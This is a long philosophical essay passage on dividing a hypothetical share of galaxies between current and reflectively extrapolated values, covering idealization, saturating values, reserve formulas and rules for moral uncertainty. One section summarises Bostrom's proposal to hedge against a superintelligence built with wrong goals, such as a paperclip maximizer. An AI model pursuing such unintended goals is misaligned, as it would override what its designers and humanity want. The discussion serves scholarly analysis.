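An older and more radical objection to extrapolated values comes from David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005). Enoch argued that subjectivists, who think that our attitudes make things valuable, have no good reason to prefer idealized attitudes to actual ones. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out the argument before replying to it. It makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and a new battery would be pointless. Likewise, if Mara's attitudes make towns valuable, it is unclear why she should improve those attitudes before consulting them.

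Enoch considered other reasons for idealizing. One is that idealizing gives more plausible answers, but he thought a theory needs more support than that, or the idealization is ad hoc. Another is that it resembles how people ordinarily deliberate, by trying to imagine their options more fully. Enoch thought people do this because they implicitly believe in values that don't depend on them. He allowed that subjectivists could make a stronger case if they admitted to revising the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it.

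Mara should be careful about taking Enoch as an ally. He thought that theories based on actual desires give hopeless answers, and he was arguing against subjectivism, not defending what people happen to want. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, explains what is wrong with using actual attitudes alone. If disapproving of something is enough to make it wrong for you, you can't be mistaken, moral progress is impossible and there is no point in reflecting. Hardly anyone who loves their home town sees their own judgment that way.

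Sobel replied that idealization does have a purpose that subjectivists can accept. For example, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. In a sense, she wants the marriage she falsely imagines, not this one. Information makes a desire respond to its object as it really is. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which the tasters cleanse their palates and nobody running the test knows which flavour is which. The organizers can see why these precautions help without an independent theory of the best flavour, because the precautions help the tasters know what each flavour is like.

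Enoch returned to the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but I think Sobel's reply succeeds against the claim that subjectivists can have no reason to idealize at all. However, the reply only supports knowing what one's options are like, which is far from giving 1,000 galaxies to a mind one can't understand.

### Correcting facts and changing ends

Suppose Mara plans to use 300 of her galaxies for towns with simulated inhabitants. She thinks the inhabitants will have rich inner lives, but they will feel nothing. If she cares about towns because of the people in them, these galaxies are worth nothing by her current values, and her plan scores 7,000 points instead of 10,000. This is the same kind of error as Fred's choice of box, and correcting it serves the values she already has.

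A defender of current values therefore can't reject all extrapolation. But the correction moves the 300 galaxies to towns with conscious inhabitants, and none to the mirrors.

Other corrections are harder to classify. Sobel gives the example of someone who has never wanted pineapple but would love it if they tried it. We could say that they always wanted food they would enjoy, and that pineapple is a means to it. The philosopher Donald Hubin takes roughly this approach. He relies on what people actually want for its own sake, and treats disappointment with something as a sign that they didn't want it in that way. Sobel goes further and lets information shape what someone wants for its own sake. If he is right, a defender of extrapolated values can argue that Mara would want the mirrors for their own sake if she had more information, just as the person in the example would want pineapple.

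The comparison is poor because trying pineapple leaves your tongue as it was, whereas Mara would need a different mind to appreciate the mirrors. Sobel's own examples depend on this kind of continuity. He points out that we happily ask local people where to eat because we expect them to be like us in the relevant ways and to know more about the restaurants. Mara has no such reason to trust a galaxy-sized mind's taste. Sobel has also argued that nobody could have an accurate impression of every possible life, since some facts about what an option is like are available only to people who haven't learned too much else. For example, a person who has experienced many first kisses can no longer experience one as a first.

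People such as Denny fall in between. He knows that the price of a piano could save several lives but hasn't vividly imagined them, so he has no false belief to correct. If someone helped him picture those lives and he changed his mind, he could probably explain the change by things he already cared about. I think the most useful test for Mara is whether a change would make sense to her now, given the reasons for it, or only after it had happened. This test resembles Yudkowsky's distinction between short and long distances, and it also leaves the cases in the middle unclear. For example, Cindy's move from average to total wellbeing might pass or fail depending on how much she cares about the principle she would be giving up.

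Correcting only Mara's factual mistakes could still change what she wants a great deal. If she loves small towns mostly because she thinks people are happiest in them, and people are actually happiest somewhere quite different, most of the towns should go. She couldn't object that a stranger had replaced her values, because the change would follow from her own concern for happiness. But if she loves her home for its own sake, she could correct every false belief she has about it and still have no reason to give any galaxies to the mirrors.

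## The case for a split: a reserve that costs little

Mara's love of home may give her no reason to build the mirrors, but she may also need only a few of her galaxies to satisfy it. One galaxy has room for more towns than she could visit in a billion lifetimes. If another galaxy of towns would add almost nothing by her current values, those values are saturating. Her extrapolated values might be scope-sensitive, meaning that each extra galaxy used for them adds about as much as the last. If both are true, she can reserve a few galaxies for towns, satisfy her current values almost completely, and give up less than 1% of what the share could achieve by her extrapolated values.

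This is the main argument for a split, because Mara doesn't have to decide whether a hypothetical self has any authority over her. If she reserves a few galaxies for her current values, she wastes only those galaxies if it does, and still gets nearly everything she currently cares about if it doesn't.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, make a similar argument about dividing resources between humans and digital minds that could get far more wellbeing from them. They compare three policies, which give everything to humans, everything to the digital minds, or 0.01% to humans and the rest to the digital minds. For a total utilitarian, the last policy is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. By ordinary human standards, it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because even 0.01% of such a future would be vastly more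 than humanity has now. They also find it plausible that a single decision-maker who is unsure about population ethics should set some resources aside for existing humans, even if that person thinks the digital minds would probably make better use of them.

### How large the reserve should be

Let *x* be the number of galaxies Mara reserves, *w* the weight on her current values, and *k* the scale at which those values saturate. A reserve of *k* galaxies satisfies her current values 63%, and a reserve of 3*k* satisfies them 95%. By her extrapolated values, each reserved galaxy costs a thousandth of the total. She then maximizes

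*w*(1 − e^(−*x*/*k*)) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*/1000).

Reserving slightly more raises the first term at a rate of (*w*/*k*)e^(−*x*/*k*) per galaxy and lowers the second at a rate of (1 − *w*)/1000. The best reserve is where the two rates are equal:

*x* = *k* · ln(1000*w* / (*k*(1 − *w*))).

If the formula gives a negative number, she should reserve nothing, and if it gives more than 1,000, she should reserve everything. The table shows the best reserve, in galaxies, for several values of *k* and *w*.

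| Saturation scale *k* | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 100 | 11 | 230 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

When *k* is 1, the weight hardly matters. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the odds on her current values by 81, but the reserve grows with the logarithm of the odds, so it increases by only 4.4 galaxies. Her current values are 99% satisfied even at a weight of 0.1, and at 0.9 the reserve still gives up less than 1% of the value as judged by her extrapolated values. She should reserve nothing only if the weight on her current values is below about one in a thousand. People who disagree strongly about the weights could therefore still agree on roughly what to do.

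When *k* is 100, the best reserve at a weight of 0.1 leaves Mara's current values only 10% satisfied, and at equal weights it uses nearly a quarter of the share. So the argument depends on how quickly her values saturate, and a *k* of 1 may be a cautious guess. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series (2025), describes a "common-sense utopia" that would fit inside our solar system. If Mara's values saturated at the scale of one solar system, or about a hundred-billionth of a galaxy, her best reserve at equal weights would be around 32 solar systems.

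Mara probably doesn't know her own *k*, but guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. Suppose the weights are equal and she reserves 6.9 galaxies because she thinks *k* is 1. If it is really 10, her current values are only 50% satisfied, when a reserve of 46 galaxies would have satisfied them 99%. If she reserves 46 galaxies when 6.9 would have been enough, she wastes about 4% of the share. If she thinks the two values of *k* are equally likely, her best reserve is about 39 galaxies, much closer to 46 than to 6.9.

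The argument fails if both sets of values are linear, meaning that every galaxy adds the same amount however many came before it. Each reserved galaxy then adds *w*/1000 and subtracts (1 − *w*)/1000, whatever the size of the reserve, so the whole share should go to whichever set of values has more weight. If the weights are equal, every division scores the same. Dividing the galaxies in proportion to the weights therefore needs a different justification, and Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that no earlier account of moral uncertainty provides one.

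### Near galaxies and far ones

*Stratified Utopia*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, applies this reasoning to the whole cosmos. Under what the essay calls mundane values, which are easy to satisfy, the near future matters more than the far future, physical things matter and not just the computations they carry out, and the focus is on what people can affect through ordinary causes. Under exotic values, which are scope-sensitive, all times matter equally, a simulated world can be as good as a physical one, and cooperating with distant civilizations that we will never meet can be worthwhile. Mundane values therefore mostly concern resources near Earth, while exotic values mostly concern distant galaxies and the far future.

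The author imagines the cosmos as an onion. The centre is something like our own world without factory farming or extreme poverty, where people still drive to school and hold ordinary jobs. In the next layer out, people live for centuries. Beyond that they have mechanical bodies, and further out still they live in simulations. The outermost layer may contain nobody, only matter arranged in whatever way is best by our idealized values, such as the machinery of light and mirrors from Carlsmith's thought experiment. Mara's towns would be near the centre.

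The author gives this outcome a likelihood of about 5%, based on four premises:

- Resources go to whichever values give them the most importance (75%).
- Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the allocation happens (50%).
- The two kinds of values still favour different resources at that time (45%).
- The allocation lasts (30%).

The author calls it naive to multiply these numbers and says further thought could easily change them. The case for the first premise is that very different processes might lead to the same allocation. In a market, people with mundane values would sell distant galaxies in return for guarantees about Earth. In a war, they would use up their forces defending Earth. Bargaining could have the same result, and so could a single ruler who held both kinds of values.

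For Mara, the first two premises hardly matter, because the galaxies are already hers and she can decide how to allocate them and what weights to use. Multiplying the probabilities of the other two gives about 14%, but the author was estimating them for a whole civilization, where contracts may be unenforceable and one group may conquer another. A low likelihood also doesn't make a split a bad idea. One commenter complained that the essay starts from an appealing future and works backwards to arguments for it. The author agreed, and explained that they wanted to know how likely stratified utopia was because it was their best guess at the most desirable future.

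The author thinks it is fair for exotic values to get 99% of the cosmos, since both sides end up almost fully satisfied. The author still finds something troubling about one side taking almost all the stars, but replies that counting stars is probably as poor a way to measure value as counting gold or land. In Mara's case, 1% is ten galaxies, and *k* must be about 2.2 for ten galaxies to satisfy her current values 99%. The formula then gives her current values exactly ten galaxies if their weight is about 0.18, and about 13 if the weights are equal. So the essay's division is close to the best one for a wide range of weights.

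The author also proposes a "Nothing-To-Mourn Principle", under which nobody should mourn the loss of something when we imagine the best future. If Mara used the whole share for mirrors, she would mourn her home, and a reserve prevents this. But a reserve can't help when people want incompatible things from one place. The author concedes that some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple on Jerusalem's Temple Mount, while others would mourn if the al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it. It is also unclear why someone with scope-sensitive values wouldn't mourn the reserve. By those values, using seven galaxies for towns is a loss of seven galaxies, and having the other 993 doesn't reduce it.

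### Mundane values are not the same as current values

The essay's author holds both mundane and exotic values today, so those two kinds don't correspond to Mara's current and extrapolated values. Someone who already wants to maximize total wellbeing has exotic current values. Someone who would still care mostly about friends and family after a million years of reflection has mundane extrapolated values. Reserving a share for current values gives up little only if those values saturate and the extrapolated ones don't.

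Suppose instead that Mara is a total utilitarian today, and that after reflection she would come to love a few particular places. The same formula applies with the roles reversed. With equal weights and a *k* of 1, she should set aside about seven galaxies for her extrapolated values and keep 993 for her current ones. If both sets of values saturate within a few galaxies, she can satisfy both with most of the share left over. If neither does, she can't hedge without a large sacrifice, except perhaps through Project B, the hybrid that serves both.

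People therefore can't use the essay's 99-to-1 figure as a general rule for dividing a share between current and extrapolated values. A utilitarian who followed it would put 99% of their share toward their extrapolated values and give up nearly everything they now care about.

### A small weight as insurance

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom 2014) makes a related argument about a superintelligent AI whose designers might fail to give it good goals. For example, they might try to make it carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, but end up with an AI whose sole goal is making paperclips. To guard against this, Bostrom suggests adding a second goal that alien AIs could help with using few resources, such as having each of them build a small object, which he calls a cookie. Our AI would then give the alien AIs some influence over its actions in return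 for cookies. The two sides couldn't communicate, so each would have to work out what the other would do. If a few of the alien AIs cared about the species that create AIs, they might use their influence to help us.

In Bostrom's formula, the AI maximizes *U*₁(1 + *γU*₂), plus a tiny extra term. *U*₁ measures success at its main goal, *U*₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that build a cookie, and *γ* sets how much the cookies matter. Bostrom sets *γ* at 0.1 and supposes that the AI controls 10¹¹ galaxies. He calculates that it would trade away 10⁹ of them to persuade 1% of the alien AIs to build cookies. Humanity would still get a thousand galaxies even if the aliens captured only 1% of the gains from this trade, 1% of them had any human-friendly values, and those values had 1% of the influence within that group.

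Bostrom seems to have made an arithmetic slip. With *γ* at 0.1, raising *U*₂ by one percentage point raises the total by 0.1%, which is worth 10⁸ galaxies, not 10⁹. Correcting this would leave humanity with a hundred galaxies instead of a thousand, but a hundred is still far more than easily satisfied values need.

Bostrom draws a general principle from this, which he calls utility diversification. If human values are easy to satisfy and the AI has astronomical resources, whether the AI gives human values some weight may matter more than whether it also gives weight to other things. For Mara, this is another reason to treat a reserve as insurance against a failed extrapolation. Bostrom adds that a mixture should include only goals that are harmless at worst, since these only dilute the result, while an evil goal could do much more damage.

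He thinks there is still a case for diversifying when values aren't easy to satisfy, though a weaker one, because one structure can sometimes satisfy two goals fairly well. In his example, we think the value of the world depends on how many duck-like things it contains, but we don't know whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. If we choose one meaning at random, there is a 50% chance the result is worthless. An AI that values both might find something that does both reasonably well. Mara's towns with machinery hidden in the buildings are a similar compromise. They rely on the two goals being compatible, and neither goal has to be easy to satisfy.

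### Small fractions and enormous losses

Bostrom proposed something like a reserve in his book *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI that turns the universe into whatever produces the most pleasure, and he preferred a version that spares the Milky Way for humans and other animals. A hundred billion other galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure. He thought this preference was consistent with placing great weight on morality.

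In *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), the mathematician Olle Häggström disputes this. What happens in the other galaxies is the same either way, so in his view it can't affect whether sparing the Milky Way is right. The choice might be between 10²⁴ beings who thrive there and 10⁴⁵ who are even happier. If morality is maximizing pleasure, choosing the smaller number would be far worse than anything anyone has done. Häggström suggests that defending the preserve as a tiny fraction of the universe may be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and denies only that it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

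The same objection applies to Mara's formula, which counts the best use of the whole share as 1 by either set of values. This gives fully satisfying her love of towns the same importance as filling a thousand galaxies with whatever is best by her extrapolated values. *Stratified Utopia* also raises the concern that exotic values may have a greater range, so that more is at stake by them. Suppose *R* times as much is at stake by Mara's extrapolated values as by her current ones. The best reserve is then *k* · ln(1000*w* / (*k*(1 − *w*)*R*)). With *k* at 1 and equal weights, the reserve falls from 6.9 galaxies to 2.3 when *R* is 100, and to nothing when *R* is 1,000.

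So a reserve sacrifices little only when we compare the two sets of values in fractional terms. That is reasonable if the weights are meant to give each set a certain amount of influence, because otherwise the set with the larger numbers would always determine the outcome. But a total utilitarian who thinks only the number of happy beings matters has no reason to accept this comparison. They could still agree to the reserve in exchange for something, or because they aren't certain of their view, but they couldn't call the loss negligible.

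### Whether current values saturate

*Stratified Utopia* uses a thought experiment to support the claim that mundane values saturate. When its author imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger, the part of them that likes weekend parties isn't pleased, and when they imagine it at a tenth of its size, that part isn't sad. They add that this may be poor evidence, because people think about "the universe" abstractly and might feel differently if they had to make real decisions about distant galaxies.

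The richest people today don't act as if they have run out of ordinary wants. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that amount. This is weak evidence, because people also keep wealth to control companies or to give it away later. But it suggests that many people find further uses for money long after their own comfort is secure.

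Some of those uses have no natural limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe people who would collect galaxies for their own sake, or who would think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000. Others might want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes that such competitive goods stay scarce even when technology can provide almost anything, because not everyone can come first. If Mara wants her towns to outnumber her neighbour's, and he fills 20 galaxies with towns, a reserve of seven is too small. *Stratified Utopia* replies that people usually show status through expensive things, and that land near Earth would be expensive while distant stars would be cheap. Rivals also have a reason to agree to limits, since a race uses up resources without changing who is ahead. But Mara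 can't make that agreement alone, so the size of her reserve might depend on her neighbour.

*No Easy Eutopia* explains that values with an upper limit are still roughly linear in practice if the limit applies to the whole universe. Suppose Mara wants the universe to contain flourishing towns and cares less about each additional one. If aliens have already built an enormous number of them, her thousand galaxies will barely change the total, so the last town she adds will matter to her almost as much as the first. Mara avoids this problem if she cares instead about particular places or about what she herself adds.

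She might also care about what happens outside her reserve. If she wants there to be no cruelty anywhere, no number of pleasant towns will satisfy her. *No Easy Eutopia* considers views that put an upper limit on the value of good things and count bad things separately. On one such view, a future falls short of half its achievable value if even one part in 10²² of its resources goes to bad things. Someone with a view like that needs limits on how the other 993 galaxies are used, and a larger reserve can't replace those limits.

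Current values might also stop saturating once they are extrapolated. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that people who learn more physics may stop thinking that "here" and "now" are special, and that people who spend time with AIs may come to care about minds of every kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect reflection to make linear values more common, and they think people with linear values usually gain little from trading with one another. This would be a serious problem for an agreement between two groups if one had permanently given up the distant galaxies because it didn't yet want them. It is less serious for Mara, because if her love of towns would grow into a wish for towns in every galaxy, that wish is part of her extrapolated values, and 993 galaxies are already set aside for those.

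She has more reason to worry if her current values are already scope-sensitive. She may love her own town for itself, but if she loves towns in general because of the people in them, a second galaxy of happy people is as good as the first. Suppose half the weight on her current values goes to her attachment to home, with a *k* of 1, and half to a linear concern for people that the mirrors do nothing to serve. If the weight on her current values is 0.6, her best reserve is still only about eight galaxies. But if that weight is above two-thirds, her concern for people outweighs her extrapolated values by itself, and she should keep all 1,000.

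## Setting the weights by credence

The two-thirds threshold and every other result of Mara's formula depend on a weight. The simplest way to set this weight is to use her credences. If she has a credence of 0.8 that she should follow her extrapolated values and 0.2 that she should follow her current ones, proportional division gives 800 galaxies to her extrapolated values and 200 to her current values.

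### What the credence is about

Mara might be 80% sure that her extrapolated self would want the mirrors, or that the extrapolation procedure will run without corrupting her. Both of these are predictions, and proportional division needs something else. It needs her credence in a claim about what she ought to do, namely that her share should serve her extrapolated values wherever they conflict with her current ones. The other 0.2 is her credence that the share should serve her current values. Lloyd builds this restriction into the example of the donor with credences of 60% and 40%. The donor knows exactly what a gift to each charity will achieve, and is unsure only which moral theory is true. (Some people deny that either set of values could be the correct one, and then it is unclear what Mara's credence would be about.)

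The restriction matters because dividing in proportion is usually a poor way to handle uncertainty about facts. Suppose Mara is certain that mirrors are the best thing to build if they work, and that towns are worth building only if the mirrors don't. She is 80% confident that they work. If she puts all 1,000 galaxies into mirrors, she can expect 800 well-used galaxies. If she divides them 800 to 200, she gets 800 with probability 0.8 and 200 with probability 0.2, an average of 680. People seem to make this mistake with their savings. Lloyd cites evidence that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund put four-fifths into stocks. Lloyd regards these choices as biases, but reports that the intuition in favour of dividing survives reflection much better when the uncertainty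 is moral.

So Mara has to separate her doubts before she divides anything. If half of her 0.2 is a fear that the procedure will go wrong, then her credence that properly extrapolated values should have the share is 0.9, and the proportional division is 900 to 100. The fear might justify some insurance, but she would have to calculate that separately.

### Each view as an owner

Lloyd's property rights theory gives a rationale for dividing this way. In the theory, a morally uncertain person imagines an owner for each view she finds at all credible. Each owner is certain that her own view is true, and receives a fraction of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that view. Owners can spend their shares in any way the person could, and can make contracts with each other. On this theory, the person should do whatever the owners' choices add up to once they have made all the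 deals they want. With only Projects A and C available, Mara's two owners have nothing to trade, so the result is 800 to 200.

The model comes from economics. A society has too few resources to satisfy everyone's wants, and property rights and trade are one way to decide who gets what. Lloyd thinks moral uncertainty is also partly a problem of scarcity, because a donor with unlimited money could give both favoured charities all the money they could use.

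Contracts matter once Project B, the hybrid, is available. The plain division puts 200 galaxies into A and 800 into C, which scores 2,000 points by Mara's current values and 8,000 by her extrapolated ones. If the owners agree to put 500 galaxies into B and 500 into C, the scores rise to 4,000 and 9,000. Any agreement that puts between 250 and 1,000 galaxies into B and the rest into C leaves neither owner worse off than under the plain division. Lloyd tentatively proposes a rule for choosing among such agreements. Each owner ranks them, and the rule selects the agreement whose lower rank from the two owners is highest. Here the rule selects the midpoint, 625 galaxies in B and 375 in C, which scores 5,000 and 8,750.

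The theory also applies when credences change. Suppose Mara gets 500 galaxies now and 500 in a century, and by then her credence in her extrapolated values has risen from 0.8 to 0.9. She should give 400 of the first batch to her extrapolated values and 100 to her current ones, then split the second batch 450 to 50. Lloyd thinks it would be inappropriate for her past credences to govern her once she has abandoned them. This is awkward for anyone who wants to reserve a share for their current values as protection against bad reflection. If reflection lowers Mara's credence in her current values to 0.01 before she has used any of the galaxies, the theory leaves those values with ten, whether the reflection enlightened or corrupted her.

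### Donors who divide their money

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend proportional division mainly by appeal to intuition. In their example, Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours soup kitchens in her home town. They think she should fund both in proportion to her credences, and they gather that many people would agree. Two features of the case make this split more plausible. Soup kitchens neither help nor hinder deworming, and both theories count this among the most important decisions Jane will ever make. Mara's towns and mirrors are similarly independent if they are in separate galaxies and don't affect one another. But her decision is highly important by both sets of values only if her current values don't saturate, since otherwise little is at stake for them after the first few galaxies.

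Kaczmarek and colleagues also point to philanthropic practice. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have promised to give away billions of dollars, apparently in line with proportional division. Their grant-making organization, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), calls its approach worldview diversification. A worldview here is a set of highly debatable moral and factual beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as improving the lives of farm animals or preventing global catastrophes.

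The practice is looser than proportional division, and some of the reasons for it have little to do with credence. Karnofsky, the organization's co-founder, explained in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that the term meant putting significant resources behind each highly plausible worldview, without specifying how much. One of his reasons was diminishing returns. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and spending ten times as much on any of them does only twice as much good. If a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good when spent on an ordinary worldview, spending everything on the best one does 10 units, and spreading the money evenly does 14. This is the argument from saturating values again, so it fails if each of Mara's galaxies is worth as much as the last. Karnofsky also imagined people with different values negotiating before they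 knew who would be rich. They might agree that anyone who ended up with vastly more than the rest should fund the others' causes, though only up to the point of diminishing returns.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money into "buckets", each serving a different worldview. It planned to size them partly by credence, but also by any unusually good opportunities a worldview offered and the deals that worldviews might strike if they were separate agents. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% for buckets focused on the long-term future and about 10% for what it called straightforward charity. The current statement, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, is closer to proportional division. The organization generally allocates money by how credible or well supported it finds each worldview, and accepts that this won't maximize impact by any single standard.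 It says it has no precise formula and suggests that smaller donors may reasonably concentrate on one area. So experienced donors do split large sums between values they can't easily compare, but their example gives little support to a figure as exact as 800 to 200.

### Backing a single view

The simplest rival to proportional division is the principle that people should act on whichever view they find most credible, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Under this principle, Mara would give all 1,000 galaxies to her extrapolated values.

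The result of this rule depends on how Mara counts views. Lloyd imagines 98 theories, each with a credence of 0.01, that rank option A best and option B worst, and one theory, with a credence of 0.02, that ranks B best and A worst. My Favourite Theory selects B, even though the person is 98% confident that B is the worst option. Mara could easily face this problem, because there are many possible extrapolation procedures. If she divides her 0.8 equally among five of them, each has a credence of 0.16, so her current values, at 0.2, become the favourite and get all the galaxies. A variant called My Favourite Option selects whichever option is most likely to be best. That helps if all five procedures lead to the same use of the galaxies, but not if each leads to a different use. Proportional division gives her current values 200 galaxies in every case.

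The most popular rule in the literature is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness, according to a moral view, is the strength of the reasons that view gives for choosing it. Expected choiceworthiness is a weighted sum like the one Mara used to compare Projects A, B and C, with her credences as the weights. Suppose she uses *x* galaxies for C and the rest for A, and each galaxy is worth 10 points by the values it serves. The total is

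0.8 × 10*x* + 0.2 × 10(1000 − *x*) = 2,000 + 6*x*.

This total rises with *x*, so all 1,000 galaxies go to her extrapolated values, for a score of 8,000, compared with 6,800 for proportional division. If a galaxy of towns is worth 50 points by her current values, the total becomes 10,000 − 2*x*, and she should keep every galaxy for towns. The best choice changes at 40 points, where her current values have four times as much at stake as her extrapolated values and a quarter as much credence.

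| Rule | Galaxies for extrapolated values | Galaxies for current values |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional division | 800 | 200 |
| My Favourite Theory | 1,000 | 0 |
| My Favourite Theory, with the 0.8 divided among five procedures | 0 | 1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal stakes | 1,000 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, current values with five times the stakes | 0 | 1,000 |

The main argument for expected choiceworthiness is that people already handle other kinds of uncertainty this way. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, points out that nobody uses one decision theory for the weather and another for elections, and that we would need an argument for treating morality differently. Without one, Mara seems to make the investors' mistake on a larger scale when she loses 1,200 points by dividing.

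Lloyd answers that the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Someone who bets on thousands of dice rolls will almost certainly do best by maximizing expected winnings, because the rolls are independent and the luck evens out. Moral uncertainty doesn't even out this way, because if Mara is wrong to follow her extrapolated values in one galaxy, she is wrong in all 1,000. That removes one justification for maximizing, but it doesn't show that she should divide the galaxies. Kaczmarek and colleagues add that a person torn between moral views should look for a good compromise between them rather than the best gamble, but this persuades only someone who already sees the views as something like parties to a dispute.

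Mara should also ask why a division appeals to her. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish wanting the world to be better from wanting to make a difference oneself, and argue that the two desires can lead to different choices. If Mara divides the galaxies to be sure she got something right, she may be putting her own record ahead of what the galaxies could achieve.

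Both approaches set the same limit on what Mara should give up to learn which values to follow. Suppose an infallible oracle could tell her. If she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she can expect 8,000 points without the oracle and 10,000 with it, so she should give up as many as 200 galaxies to consult it. In the property rights model, each owner is certain that the oracle will favor her values. The owner for extrapolated values already has 800 galaxies, so she would also accept a loss of up to 200 from the total, and the other owner would gladly agree. Lloyd finds the same agreement in a similar case. No such oracle exists, but the calculation suggests that Mara should be willing to use a good deal of her share to work out which values to follow before she commits the rest.

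### Comparing the stakes

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires a common scale, and Makins describes two obstacles to this. First, moral views can have such different conceptions of what makes an act choiceworthy that comparing their scores is meaningless. Second, even when views share a conception, nothing in them fixes the units of their scores, which is the scaling problem already seen with the giraffes and canaries.

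This can reverse the answer in Mara's case. Suppose that by her extrapolated values a galaxy of mirrors is worth 100 galaxies of towns, and by her current values a galaxy of towns is worth 100 galaxies of mirrors. If she measures everything in galaxies of towns, she has a credence of 0.8 that a galaxy of mirrors is worth 100 and a credence of 0.2 that it is worth 0.01. The average is about 80, so she should build only mirrors. If she measures everything in galaxies of mirrors, she has a credence of 0.2 that a galaxy of towns is worth 100 and a credence of 0.8 that it is worth 0.01. The average is about 20, so she should build only towns.

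Open Philanthropy faced the same problem when comparing chickens with humans. If a chicken's life is worth either 1% of a human's or nothing, and the two views are equally credible, the average is 0.5%, which is enough to justify spending a great deal on chickens. But if the chicken's life is the fixed unit, a human life is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so the average is astronomical too and chickens hardly count. Open Philanthropy found the first method more intuitive but had no clear principle for choosing it.

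Lloyd concludes that comparisons between moral theories are probably impossible. His main example is total utilitarianism, which counts the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism, which counts the average. Suppose the world's population could grow from 6 billion to 24 billion if average happiness fell by half. If one unit of total happiness matters as much under the first theory as one unit of average happiness does under the second, the change matters 12 billion times more under the first. Giving each unit of average happiness far more weight would avoid this, but would have equally implausible results for other changes. The example shows that some pairs of theories are hard to compare, but not that all are. People do seem to understand the remark that killing animals is a much graver wrong if animals have rights, though Lloyd interprets it as a comparison with other wrongs within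 a single theory.

### Fanaticism

Even with a common scale, expected choiceworthiness can let a view that Mara thinks almost certainly false control the whole share. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate it with a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. The right room contains one collapsed person, and there is a 50% chance that the left room contains four people. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and a credence of 0.01 in a theory of absolute duties that scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot chooses the right room because of a theory in which it has almost no credence. Szabo and colleagues define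 fanaticism formally and prove that, by their definition, maximizing expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a rule can be.

Suppose Mara has a credence of only 0.01 in following her extrapolated values, but a galaxy of mirrors is 1,000 times as important by those values as a galaxy of towns is by her current ones. Each galaxy of mirrors has an expected score of 10, against 0.99 for towns, so she gives up every town. The worry is realistic, because Carlsmith's galaxy-brained self makes this kind of claim when he warns that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Under proportional division, her extrapolated values get ten galaxies at a credence of 0.01, however much is supposedly at stake.

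Defenders of expected choiceworthiness can reply that sensitivity to stakes is often sensible. People wear seatbelts although they probably won't crash, and someone who thinks eating meat is probably fine might still avoid it because of a small chance that it is seriously wrong. Makins, who regards fanaticism as a real problem, calls it and sensitivity to stakes "two sides of the same coin". Proportional division avoids fanaticism, but it is also insensitive to stakes. Lloyd considers a version of a theory that makes everything 100 times more important. Moving credence from the original theory to the amplified one doesn't change the division, which seems wrong if the two are comparable. Lloyd answers that they aren't, so the defence of proportional division depends partly on his arguments against comparison.

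But ignoring the stakes has an advantage for Mara that it might not have in other cases, because she can't understand her extrapolated values well enough to check how much is at stake according to them. A rule that favours larger claimed stakes is dangerous when the person applying it can't tell whether they are exaggerated.

Other rules can avoid fanaticism without dividing anything. Szabo and colleagues propose ranking options by their median score, weighted by credence. With only two views, an option's weighted median is its score under the view with more than half the credence, so Mara would again give all 1,000 galaxies to her extrapolated values. Mara's formula also avoids fanaticism, by rescaling both views so that the best use of the whole share counts as 1, but in the linear case it still gives every galaxy to the more credible view. If she wants a split in the linear case, she needs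 a reason other than avoiding fanaticism.

### Where proportional division fails

If Mara's current values saturate, proportional division gives them far more galaxies than are needed to satisfy them. With a weight of 0.2 and a saturation scale of one galaxy, the formula for the best reserve gives about 5.5 galaxies, which satisfies her current values 99.6%. Proportional division gives them 200. The extra 194 or so would add almost nothing by her current values, but by her extrapolated values they would be worth nearly a fifth of the share. In Lloyd's model, the owner of those galaxies would have reason to sell them only if the other owner had something she wanted, such as galaxies closer to home. Proportional division is therefore more plausible when both sets of values are roughly linear.

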